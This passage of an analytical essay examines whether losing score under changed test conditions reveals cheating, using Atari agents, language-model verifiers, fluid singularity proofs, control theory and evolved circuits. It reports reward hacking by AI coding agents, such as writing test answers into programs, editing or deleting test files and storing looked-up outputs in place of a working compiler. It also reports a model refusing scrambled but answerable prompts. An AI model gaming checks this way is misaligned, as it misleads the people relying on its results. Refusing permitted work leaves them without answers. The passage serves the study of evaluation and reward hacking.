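In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The best network made a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it to score many points quickly. This is a legitimate strategy that the best reinforcement learning programs also use. But from other starting conditions, the same network lost quickly with only a few points.

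The Pong results are even clearer because scores can only range from −21, when the player loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point. After shorter training, one network averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 20.7 across games that differed only in the number of idle moves at the start. The largest possible standard deviation is about 21, so nearly every game must have been won or lost by close to the maximum margin, with roughly as many wins as losses.

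The way the search chose its winners may be part of the reason. Each copy played only one game per round, so a copy that happened to suit its starting position could outrank a more reliable one. Some of these networks may also have relied on the emulator being predictable, much as the Brute did, and repeated a rally that always beat the computer opponent. The search method clearly mattered, because Pong networks produced by a related OpenAI method won 21–0 every time when the researchers tested them in the same way.

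In this experiment, a large loss of score from a new starting position was a poor guide to cheating. Rejecting every network that lost most of its score in some games would have removed the blinking exploit, but also the tunnel in Breakout and two of the three Pong players.

### Later practice

Sticky actions have since become the default in the "v5" versions of the Atari environments, again with a probability of 0.25. They address memorization, but researchers have had to handle other flaws in the evaluator one at a time. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) introduced a limit on how long a game may stay stuck, because some games froze forever whatever the player did.

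The same paper describes a collapse caused entirely by the evaluator. When a player reached a million points in Asterix, the emulator reported a reward of minus one million. An agent playing almost perfectly repeatedly appeared to lose all its points, and its final score could be anywhere between zero and a million, so a weaker agent could score higher. The researchers found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and recommended watching for very large negative rewards. *First return, then explore* (2020), which tested the search method Go-Explore, reports the same error in Montezuma's Revenge. Its researchers fixed the environment, and their agents then beat the human record of 1.2 million.

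Montezuma's Revenge also contained a bug that apparently nobody had documented before *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026). In the middle room of each level, a player carrying a key can jump from a rope onto the platform where a skull rolls back and forth. The game then takes the key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and collect the reward repeatedly, without limit. This loop doesn't seem to need split-second timing, so a player that watches the screen might well keep it going under sticky actions. The researchers detected uses of the bug directly, by comparing the screen with an image of the room and checking whether the agent had just jumped off the rope.

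## Renamed objects and unseen tests: the rule applied to language models

Researchers had to rely on their own judgement that a delay of a few milliseconds would not hurt a competent Atari player. For some language model tasks, they can prove that a change to the test leaves a correct answer correct.

Developers now train many of these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many answers, and a program called a verifier checks each one. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed, whether or not they passed for the intended reason.

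### A list of trains in place of a rule

Helff and colleagues call their renaming method Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. In their simplest example, train0 has a red car, called car0, and goes east, while train1 has a blue car, called car1, and goes west. The model has to write a logical rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one, and that captures the pattern behind them. One such rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The shortcut is to write that train0 goes east and train1 goes west.

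A verifier that only checks whether each train gets the right direction accepts both answers. It can't compare the answer with a stored rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways. So the researchers check the answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name, such as t1 for train0, but keeps its attributes. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

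A real rule must still work after the objects are renamed. Suppose the facts of the puzzle and the rule together imply that train0 goes east. If we replace every old name in that reasoning with its new name, we get an equally valid argument that t1 goes east. The rule itself doesn't change, because it contains no names. The argument also works in reverse, so the rule can't classify any extra trains as eastbound. The list must fail because it doesn't include t1.

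The same proof covers honest mistakes, because a wrong rule that uses no names fails both checks and so never counts as a shortcut. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second must depend on a name. It doesn't have to be a pure list, since a good rule with a special exception for train7 would also fail the second check.

Renaming also exposes lists disguised as rules. For one puzzle, GPT-5 listed the eastbound trains indirectly, by writing that a train goes east if it has one of several individually named cars.

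### Which models wrote lists

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. Eight models that they classed as trained without verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. The classification of OpenAI's models is a presumption.

GPT-5 mini, which they classed as trained with verifiable rewards, wrote more lists when given more computation per puzzle. The last column of the table shows the number of shortcuts divided by the number of puzzles for which the model found no real rule.

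| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts per unsolved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 68% | 32 | about 10% |
| High | 80% | 84 | about 40% |

(The researchers' counts by difficulty add up to 83 for high effort, not 84.) The extra effort produced more real rules as well as more lists, so without the verifier's second check, a real improvement would have looked larger than it was.

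Across all models, the researchers counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of these. It wrote more shortcuts at the harder levels mostly because there were more puzzles it could not solve. At levels 6 to 10, it failed to find a real rule for about 65 of the 250 puzzles and wrote a shortcut for 57 per cent of those. At levels 16 to 20, it failed on about 242 and wrote a shortcut for 76 per cent.

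Newer results weaken the link with the training method. In July 2026 the researchers' public *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* had 56 entries, some of them the same model at different effort settings, and 30 had no shortcuts. These 30 included GPT-5.4 Mini and many other reasoning models. Gemini 3 Flash solved 81 per cent of the puzzles, almost as many as GPT-5, without writing any lists. OpenAI's models, including the open-weight ones, accounted for about 97 per cent of all the shortcuts on the board. More effort did not always lead to more lists. GPT-5 nano wrote 70 at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, while the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B wrote 4, 57 and 11. The board had no Claude models and no models from late 2026.

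So training with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce this shortcut, and we can't tell from the leaderboard which part of OpenAI's training produced it. These results all come from one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to areas such as mathematics.

### Training with and without the second check

To test whether the verifier can cause the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, for about 500 steps each. One copy received its reward from the ordinary check and the other from the check on renamed puzzles. The highest possible reward was 10.

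In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the ordinary check kept rising while the one on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that a weak verifier can teach a model to write lists, although it comes from a single pair of runs with a small model.

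A larger experiment with programming tasks found no such growth. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems. Zhang rewarded one version of each model using the roughly three tests that came with each problem, and the other using about a hundred extra tests. With the smaller set of tests, some wrong programs earned reward, but the share of such programs was already at its long-run level in the first training steps. Over 400 steps, it stayed flat in two models and fell in the third. Zhang's explanation is that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them a new exploit.

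The difference may be how widely each shortcut works. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so a model can learn it as one habit, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests usually helps with only one problem.

### Unseen tests for programs

For programs, the usual counterpart to renaming is a set of hidden tests. A correct program should pass any correct test, but a program with an ordinary bug may pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one. So hidden tests can't separate cheating from error the way renaming can.

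*EvilGenie*, a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI on 154 hard problems from programming contests. For each problem, the agent got a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, the visible tests and the script that runs them. It had ten minutes and could read or edit every file, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or change the script.

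The tests were sound on 145 of the problems. The table covers the three agents' programs that passed every visible test on those problems. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Verdict after review | Passed all hidden tests | Failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 258 | 4 |
| Heuristic that does not solve the general problem | 3 | 3 |
| Answers to the tests written into the program | 0 | 2 |
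| Agent changed or deleted the test files | 6 | 0 |

Both programs with copied answers failed a hidden test, but four of the nine programs that failed one were honest attempts. The three heuristics that passed everything, all from Claude Code, did so because the contest's own tests covered the possible inputs poorly. In the six cases in the bottom row, Gemini had tampered with the test files but also written a correct program, which passed the hidden tests.

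On the other nine problems, the tests were faulty. One problem has many correct pairs of numbers, but for the input 1 the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. An agent can hardly pass such a test without copying the answer. Codex copied answers on four of the nine problems. For each agent, one program with copied answers also passed the hidden tests.

Language models that read the submitted program did better than hidden tests. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes as judges, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program, which had an adjustable parameter. The comparison may somewhat favour the judges, because people reviewed every flagged program but only spot-checked the rest. They could have missed cheating that no automatic method flagged. Also, only 12 of the 308 submissions used to compare the judges were true cases of cheating. Gabor and colleagues warn that judges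 have done worse on larger programs.

An agent can also cheat and solve the problem in the same program. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes 150 runs in which a small model's program contained a shortcut but passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of these programs had special branches for the visible inputs alongside a routine that also solved the hidden cases. Passing the hidden tests correctly indicated that the programs worked, but wrongly suggested that the model hadn't tried to cheat.

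### Honest programs that lose most of their score

In larger projects, failures on hidden tests are often large even without deliberate cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them as a real user would, without adding new requirements.

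In one case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier candidate from the same search was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Its retained score R was therefore about 0.8, against 0 for the table, but the search kept the table because it used only the visible score.

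The rule works well on that pair, but less well on a database that passed all the visible tests and 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each type of query, and the pieces could not share information when a query combined types. Zhao and colleagues count this gap as reward hacking in their measurements, but they also write that the agent was not cheating deliberately. In their classification, deliberate exploits were rare and incomplete systems like this one were much more common.

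Zhang found something similar in short programs. One model produced 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, and a careful audit confirmed real bugs in only about 48 per cent of them, after weighting. Many of the other failures came from the test suites. The largest category of wrong programs showed no signs of cheating.

A program can also fit a bad test without containing an obvious trick. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming tasks in which some test cases were wrong. The models seldom wrote the expected answer directly into the program. More often, they changed its general logic until it fitted the wrong test, which is harder for a reviewer to spot.

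### When the model has to answer again

Isomorphic Perturbation Testing scores one finished answer twice. Other studies from 2026 change the problem and have the model answer again. Even a change that provably preserves the correct answer may make that answer harder to find.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* that models do well on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, partly because they remember the public code. They renamed files, classes and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code without changing what it does. The share of bugs fixed fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, giving R values of 0.75 to 0.92. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

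This could mean that the models relied on memory, but names also help a programmer who has memorized nothing. Replacing "Query" with "Ledger" turns a useful clue about what a piece of code does into a misleading one. A control therefore used 110 bugs reported after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, which that model could hardly have memorized. The model fixed 17.27 per cent of them with or without the changes. This supports the memory explanation, but the result rests on only 19 fixed bugs. The same model lost about a quarter of its successes on the older bugs, and a similar loss here would have been four or five bugs.

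Remembering a well-known code base is also not clearly an exploit. In one of the researchers' examples, the model took 37 actions to fix a bug in the original code and 217 to fix it in the renamed version, and it submitted the same repair both times. Knowing the code saved it time, as it would save an experienced engineer time.

A model can lose much of its score on altered mathematics problems without having used a shortcut. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. They told the model how to undo most of the changes. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent on average. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Some open models fell to zero on versions that split words into single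 letters, which the researchers attribute to how these models break text into pieces. Someone applying the rule would mistake Claude's refusals for cheating.

The checker can also be at fault, because it may not recognize a rewritten answer even when the answer is provably still correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) took correct answers to mathematics problems, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, and ran them through four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of the rewritten answers. For one checker, 93 per cent of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end.

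### Shortcuts that do not use names

The train puzzles avoid these problems because the answer stays fixed and the checker only applies it to new names. A failure then has only one possible cause, so the conclusion is much firmer than one based on extra noise or a different time step. But passing the renamed check only rules out shortcuts that depend on the names.

A model could describe each eastbound train by its cars instead of its name. It might write that a train goes east if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or three short green ones, and so on, with one description per train. As long as no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, this answer passes both checks, because renaming doesn't change the colours or lengths. The answer is still a list of individual trains, and to expose that, the researchers would need new trains that follow the same pattern.

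Other shortcuts would also survive new examples. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reach the correct answer to a science or mathematics problem by guessing or searching, without the derivation the problem was meant to test. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near that value until the product matched. This method would still work if the variables were renamed or the number were replaced with another product of six consecutive primes.

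Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the problem was supposed to test number theory. They estimate that such shortcuts account for between 8 and 44 per cent of the correct answers from the leading models they tested. But the six primes are correct, and someone who only wanted to know them would call the search a good solution.

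## Genuine discoveries that are fragile

Many of the legitimate solutions that failed in the Atari and programming tests were also poor. A Pong player that loses from half its starting positions hasn't exploited the test, but nobody would want to use it. Results that are correct in every detail and still fail under the slightest disturbance are a stronger objection to the rule. The clearest cases are in mathematics, because mathematicians can check a solution without disturbing it.

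### Singularities that need exact starting data

Fluid equations predict how a flow develops from its starting state. The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity, which is a fluid's internal friction, and the Euler equations leave it out. A singularity, or blow-up, occurs when a flow starts smooth but some quantity in it becomes infinite within a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026) gives the example of an impossibly fast vortex. No real fluid does this, so the equations stop describing fluids at a singularity.

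Wang and colleagues call a singularity stable if it still forms after a slight change to the starting state, and unstable if any slight change diverts the flow away from it. A pencil balanced exactly on its point is similarly unstable. Its position is a valid solution of the equations of motion, but the smallest push makes it fall.

A short calculation shows why the starting data must be infinitely precise. Suppose the blow-up would happen at time t = 1, and a disturbance starts at a fraction ε of the size of the flow. Near this kind of blow-up, an unstable disturbance grows as a power of the time remaining:

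size of disturbance = ε / (1 − t)^μ, where μ is positive.

The disturbance becomes as large as the flow when 1 − t = ε^(1/μ). With μ = 1 and an error of one part in a million, the flow stays close to the blow-up until a millionth of the time is left, then departs from it. More accurate starting data only delays the departure. If the score measures whether the flow blows up, the retained score R is 1 with no disturbance and 0 with any disturbance in an unstable direction, however small.

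### How neural networks found them

Researchers usually look for a singularity by simulating the fluid step by step. The computer rounds its numbers at every step, and these small errors push the simulated flow off an unstable path. Step-by-step simulation therefore has the same effect as applying the rule of thumb, which helps explain why earlier numerical work had mostly found stable singularities.

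Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by removing time from the search. They looked for self-similar singularities, which keep the same shape while growing taller and narrower. One of their three systems was the Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos (CCF) equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid behaviour. Its self-similar solutions have the form

ω(x, t) = Ω(y) / (1 − t), with y = x / (1 − t)^(1 + λ).

Here ω is the vorticity, or local rate of spin, Ω is the fixed shape, and λ controls how fast the shape narrows. With λ = 0.4713 and one hundredth of the time left, the shape is 100 times taller and about 880 times narrower than at the start. Substituting this form into the CCF equation removes time altogether:

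Ω + ((1 + λ)y − U)Ω′ − ΩU′ = 0,

where U is a velocity calculated from Ω, and a prime means the rate of change with y. Any smooth shape that satisfies this equation gives a blow-up, whether stable or unstable. The researchers could therefore look for the shape without having to keep a simulated flow balanced.

They represented each shape with a physics-informed neural network, which takes a position and returns the values of the solution there. If those values do not satisfy the equation exactly, its left-hand side differs from zero by an amount called the residual. Training adjusts the network and λ together to shrink the residual at many positions. The researchers also built known properties of the solution into the network, such as its symmetry and how it fades at great distances.

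This training uses an optimizer and an evaluator, and the optimizer can get a perfect score without doing the task, because a fluid that never moves satisfies the equation exactly. Anima Anandkumar's 2026 blog post *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* describes such trivial solutions as a common failure in a related search. A motionless fluid would also pass many robustness tests, since its residual is zero at every position and for every λ.

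### Checks that replaced robustness

Wang and colleagues could not test their singularities by checking whether they survived a small disturbance, because a correct unstable singularity would not survive one either. Instead, they measured the largest residual on a dense grid of positions. The best residuals were around 10⁻¹³, close to the rounding limit of the computer's arithmetic, but others were much larger. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (Wang, Léger and colleagues, November 2025) improved the accuracy for two of the three systems.

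| System | Solutions | Residual, September 2025 | Residual, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCF equation | Stable and first unstable | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF equation | Second unstable | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Flow through porous material | Stable and first three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹¹ |
| Boussinesq equations, for flow driven by differences in density | Stable and first three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | not studied |

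The other main check was a stability analysis. The researchers approximated the equations around each solution and counted the independent kinds of small disturbance that would grow. The n-th unstable solution had exactly n of them, counting only disturbances with the same symmetry as the solution. Reaching the third unstable singularity would thus require setting three features of the starting state exactly right. The researchers treated this count as evidence that the solutions were real and that they had not missed any in the range they searched.

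A solution with a small residual can still be inaccurate. The September work put λ at 0.4703 for the second unstable CCF solution, while the more accurate November work put it at about 0.4713. The November researchers also trained networks from different random starting weights, at a fixed λ near the fourth unstable solution for porous flow. With the ordinary training method, every run reached a residual of about 10⁻⁶, yet the solutions differed by about 10⁻⁴ on average and by up to 10⁻³ where they were steepest. At most one of them could be as accurate as its residual suggested.

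The steep regions had dominated training and hidden errors elsewhere. When the researchers reduced those regions' influence on training, separate runs agreed to about 10⁻⁸, and the team confirmed the fourth solution. Rerunning the search with new random weights was a good robustness test here because the starting weights should make no difference to the solution it finds. Varying the fluid's starting state would have been a bad test of whether the solution was real, because that state does affect the outcome.

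A solution that is more fragile to one change can be more robust to another. More unstable singularities have smaller values of λ and form faster, so friction has less time to smooth them out. Wang and colleagues considered the CCF equation with friction that smooths fine detail more strongly when a number α is higher. Their results suggest that blow-up can happen for α up to 1/(1 + λ), which is about 0.62 for the first unstable solution and 0.68 for the second. The second solution is therefore more sensitive to changes in the starting state, but it seems to withstand stronger friction.

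### Are the blow-ups proved in 2026 stable?

The 2025 solutions were very accurate approximations, and proofs of blow-up for the full equations followed a year later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The proof checker Lean had verified the result. In this solution, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest (Lei and Ren, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, 2026).

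Proofs of blow-up without an outside force followed. OpenAI constructed one for the Euler equations, and Zheng (2026) explained it that October in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*. In November, Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu published another, and Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blow-up for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations. Anthropic's Claude found the Navier–Stokes proof under their guidance, according to Zhang (2026) in *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations*. Both November proofs have Lean versions.

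None of these results includes a proof of stability. Zheng writes that stability under changes to the starting state "is not established here". *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) proves that some smooth starting velocity leads to blow-up, but leaves open what happens from nearby velocities.

Their method suggests that the starting velocity is delicate. They add a sequence of waves, each finer than the one before, and the steep velocity changes in one wave amplify the next. Each new wave must turn to the right orientation before it can amplify its successor. When the researchers correct the errors this process leaves, they choose the starting velocity "to avoid exciting growing modes", meaning disturbances the flow would amplify. A construction that needs such care could easily fail after a small change, but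 the need for care doesn't prove that it does.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes a different strategy for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations. Alpöge and Buckmaster built an approximate solution numerically and used perturbation theory to show that an exact one exists nearby. Their argument accounts for the error in the approximation, but it does not imply that a fluid starting from a slightly different state would also blow up, and Tao's summary mentions no such result.

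Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) proved in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* that blow-up forces are dense, which sounds like stability but is weaker. Density means that any given smooth force has a blow-up force arbitrarily close to it, for a suitable measure of closeness. Stability would require every force close enough to a blow-up force to cause blow-up as well. Similarly, there is a fraction arbitrarily close to any number, but an arbitrarily small change can turn a fraction into a number that isn't one.

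Some forms of stability are known for blow-ups that start from less smooth flows. Alpöge and colleagues cite a stable Euler blow-up by Elgindi, Ghoul and Masmoudi. A table in *Sharp Finite-Time Blow-Up for Unforced Axisymmetric Euler Without Swirl via Multiscale Data* (2026) lists two others as stable in a restricted sense, meaning that they survive only disturbances that meet a finite number of exact conditions.

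Unlike the proved results, a numerical candidate from September 2026 appears stable but has not been proved. In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) used a physics-informed network to find an approximate blow-up with no boundary and no outside force. In their solution, the flow in the rescaled coordinates carries disturbances outwards from the centre, which should help them die away. They reduced the question of stability to a large but finite list of estimates that still need to be verified. Tao (2026) wrote on Mathstodon that the candidate "appears to be numerically stable" but that a rigorous demonstration might still take enormous effort.

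The proved singularities are not known to be robust, so someone who used robustness to decide which result to believe would choose the unproved candidate that looks robust.

### An optimal controller with a one per cent margin

The LQG regulator, from control engineering, is an example simple enough to work out in full. It controls a system with linear equations, a cost based on squared quantities, and random disturbances that follow a bell curve. It combines an estimator, which works out the state of the system from noisy measurements, with a feedback rule that acts on the estimate. Engineers knew that the feedback rule alone tolerates large errors in the strength of the actuator, the device that carries out its commands. John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) showed that no such tolerance is guaranteed once the estimator is added.

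Doyle's example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v.

A prime means the rate of change with time. The controller receives only the measurement y, which includes sensor noise v, and sets the control signal u. A random disturbance w of strength σ acts on both variables. The number m is the actuator's gain relative to its assumed value, so the design assumes m = 1. The controller is designed to minimize the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q is the weight on errors relative to control effort.

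Standard theory gives the best controller exactly. It sets u to −f times the sum of the two estimated variables, and it corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the actual measurement and the expected one. The two constants are

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

To see what happens when m is not exactly 1, we need the characteristic polynomial of the whole system:

(s² + (f − 2)s + 1)(s² + (d − 2)s + 1) + (m − 1)df(2s − 1).

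The system is stable if every root has a negative real part, and that is possible only if every coefficient is positive. The constant term gives the condition

1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

With q = σ = 60, both square roots equal 8, so d and f are 10 and df is 100. The condition becomes m < 1.01, so an actuator just over 1 per cent stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. Applying the full stability test to the polynomial also gives a lower limit on m of about 0.93. With q = σ = 9,996, df rises to 10,404, and an excess of about one part in ten thousand makes the system unstable.

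The estimator causes the narrow margin. If the controller could measure x₁ and x₂ directly, the polynomial would be s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, and with f = 10 the system would be stable for any gain above 0.2.

Yet the LQG controller is optimal for the problem Doyle stated. When m = 1, the system is stable, and any other controller has a higher average cost. The calculation contains no error like the one that gave energy to Sims's twitching swimmers, and a real system that matched the model would achieve the calculated cost. The problem includes no penalty for failing at m = 1.02, so the optimization doesn't sacrifice any performance at m = 1 to prevent that failure. An engineer who meant the controller for imprecise actuators could fairly call the cost formula incomplete. That is a reason to change the formula, but the original score was still correct for the problem as stated.

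Whether a test reveals the fragility also depends on how long it runs. At m = 1.02, the unstable part of the motion doubles about every 16 time units, compared with less than one time unit without any control. In a trial lasting five time units, it would grow by only about a quarter, which could look like a mild loss of performance even though the long-run cost is infinite.

Jean Carlson and Doyle later argued that this kind of fragility is common in designed and evolved systems. Their 1999 theory of highly optimized tolerance describes systems that cope well with the disturbances they are tuned for and badly with others. One of their models is a forest in which firebreaks limit the damage from sparks.

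In a simplified version of this trade-off, a forest has two halves of 100 hectares each, and 99 per cent of fires start in the north. The owner can divide the forest into at most 22 plots, and each fire burns one plot. The best plan has 20 plots in the north and 2 in the south, for an average loss of 5.45 hectares per fire. An even division would lose 9.1. But if 99 per cent of fires start in the south instead, the optimized plan loses 49.6 hectares per fire and the even plan still loses 9.1. This is a large change, unlike Doyle's 1 per cent, but the cause is similar. The plan reduced the average loss by leaving large plots where the owner expected few fires.

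### Thompson's tone discriminator

The hardest case to classify is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). The circuit could use an area of 100 logic cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections can be changed by loading a new string of bits. The evolutionary search loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played it both tones and measured its output.

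Thompson gave the circuit no clock signal, which ordinary digital circuits use to measure time and keep their parts in step. The cells respond within nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to complete a cycle, so the circuit had to produce slow behaviour from very fast parts. After several thousand generations, it gave a steady high output for one tone and a steady low output for the other.

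Thompson found that only about a third of the cells mattered. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet disabling them made the circuit worse. They presumably influenced the others through physical effects that digital designers try to exclude, such as small changes in the power supply.

The circuit worked over a range of about 10 degrees Celsius, roughly the range of laboratory temperatures during the search, and deteriorated outside it. It also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson moved the population of circuits to another area of the same chip, the best one no longer performed perfectly, but about 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

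One could see this as an exploit. The evaluator was one patch of one chip at room temperature, and the circuit relied on properties the manufacturer did not guarantee. If the task was to design a circuit for any chip of that model, the high score was misleading, much like the score of a controller that relies on one of Jakobi's artefacts.

But the circuit wasn't tested in a simulator, so it had no simulator errors to exploit. The properties it used were real, and it did tell the tones apart. Manufacturers of conventional electronics also specify a temperature range, and nobody calls a circuit a cheat for failing outside it. Thompson's circuit was a genuine solution to the task he scored. Its failure under other conditions showed that the solution was narrower than someone might have assumed.

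Thompson's later work supports this reading. Thompson tested each candidate on several chips from different factories and at different temperatures, so a circuit could score well only by working on all of them. In 2000, Thompson and Paul Layzell reported that such a search had produced a much sturdier tone discriminator. They had also provided a stable clock signal that circuits could use to measure time. The first circuit's fragility therefore seems to have come from the narrow range of test conditions and the lack of a clock, rather than from anything inherent in evolved circuits.

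### Is a fragile result useless anyway?

Defenders of the rule can accept these examples and reply that the distinction makes no practical difference. A walking robot will fall over on a real floor whether its gait exploits the simulator or is genuine but fragile, so rejecting the gait is right in both cases.

This reply fails for the singularities. The researchers wanted to know whether smooth flows can blow up, and one example settles that, even if no real fluid could ever follow it. A defender of the rule might reasonably answer that changing the starting state was never a fair way to change the test. But someone has to analyse the solution to know that the starting state matters so much, and the rule was meant to work without that understanding.

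The reply is much stronger for Doyle's controller. Nobody should connect it to an actuator whose strength is known only to within 5 per cent. But an engineer who took the collapse as a sign of an exploit would look for a bug in the simulator and find none. The remedy is to include gain errors in the cost or to measure the actuator more accurately. The fragile controller is also still useful as a benchmark. No controller can have a lower cost when m = 1, so comparing a sturdier design with it shows how much performance the engineer gives up for the extra tolerance.

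Whether Thompson's circuit is usable depends on the application. A company could not rely on the same design to work on thousands of chips. Someone who needed only one device, in a room with a steady temperature, could use it and could evolve the design further if the chip had to be replaced. A fragile result can also be a starting point for a more robust one, as with the brittle action sequences that Go-Explore finds in Atari games. Discarding either result the first time it failed would waste most of the work of finding it.

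## Exploits that survive every change of conditions

An engineer who rejects every fragile result will lose some good ones. Approving an exploit because it kept its score when the test changed is a harder mistake to notice, since nobody has a reason to look further into a result that passed.

To see why some exploits pass, it helps to split the evaluator into two steps. It first runs a candidate x under conditions d, which produces an outcome, such as a landed aircraft or a sorted list. A scoring function g then turns that outcome into a number:

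score(x, d) = g(outcome(x, d)).

New seeds, sensor noise, different starting states and new inputs all belong to d, so they can affect the score only by changing the outcome. If g gives the same high value c to every outcome the candidate can produce, the score is c under all conditions, and the retained score is R(d) = c/c = 1. Using a larger disturbance or averaging over a thousand trials doesn't change this.

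### Tests that an empty answer can pass

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and counting how many tests each changed version passes. Lehman and colleagues report that when MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. This version passed because the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, and an empty list has no numbers out of order. Longer lists or different numbers would not have exposed the exploit, because the output would still have been empty.

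In another GenProg experiment, researchers scored each program by how closely its output matched the right answers, which they kept in text files. One evolved program deleted those files. The scoring code then gave every program in the population a perfect score, although they were clearly broken. In the formula, this candidate replaced g with a constant. As long as the files stayed missing, rerunning the population on new inputs would have given every program an R of 1.

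Benchmarks for language models have had the same fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites an earlier audit which found that τ-bench, a test for agents that use software tools, counted empty responses as successes.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

The code that scored Sims's falling creatures worked as written. It measured average ground speed during ten simulated seconds, and a tall body covers ground when it topples.

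A rough calculation shows why this exploit is so steady. If a rigid pole of height L tips over without its foot slipping, its centre ends up L/2 to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is L/20. A ten-metre pole scores half a metre per second. If gravity is a tenth weaker, the pole takes about 5 per cent longer to fall, but it still lies in the same place after ten seconds. A little noise in the joints changes even less. A nearly frictionless floor would defeat the exploit, because the pole's centre would drop almost straight down, but most walking creatures would fail on that floor too.

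Sims solved the problem by changing g without changing the physics. He let each creature settle before scoring began, so that energy from the initial fall no longer counted.

A new scoring rule can have its own loophole. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest, so a motionless tower would score nothing. Creatures evolved with a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole upwards while falling head first, and scored nearly ten times as high as the real jumpers. Krcah discovered the trick by watching them.

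### Flaws in every version of the simulator

Feldt's aircraft brake is a different case because the flaw was in the simulated physics, so it affected the outcome. The exploit could survive changes of conditions because every version of the test used the same faulty calculation.

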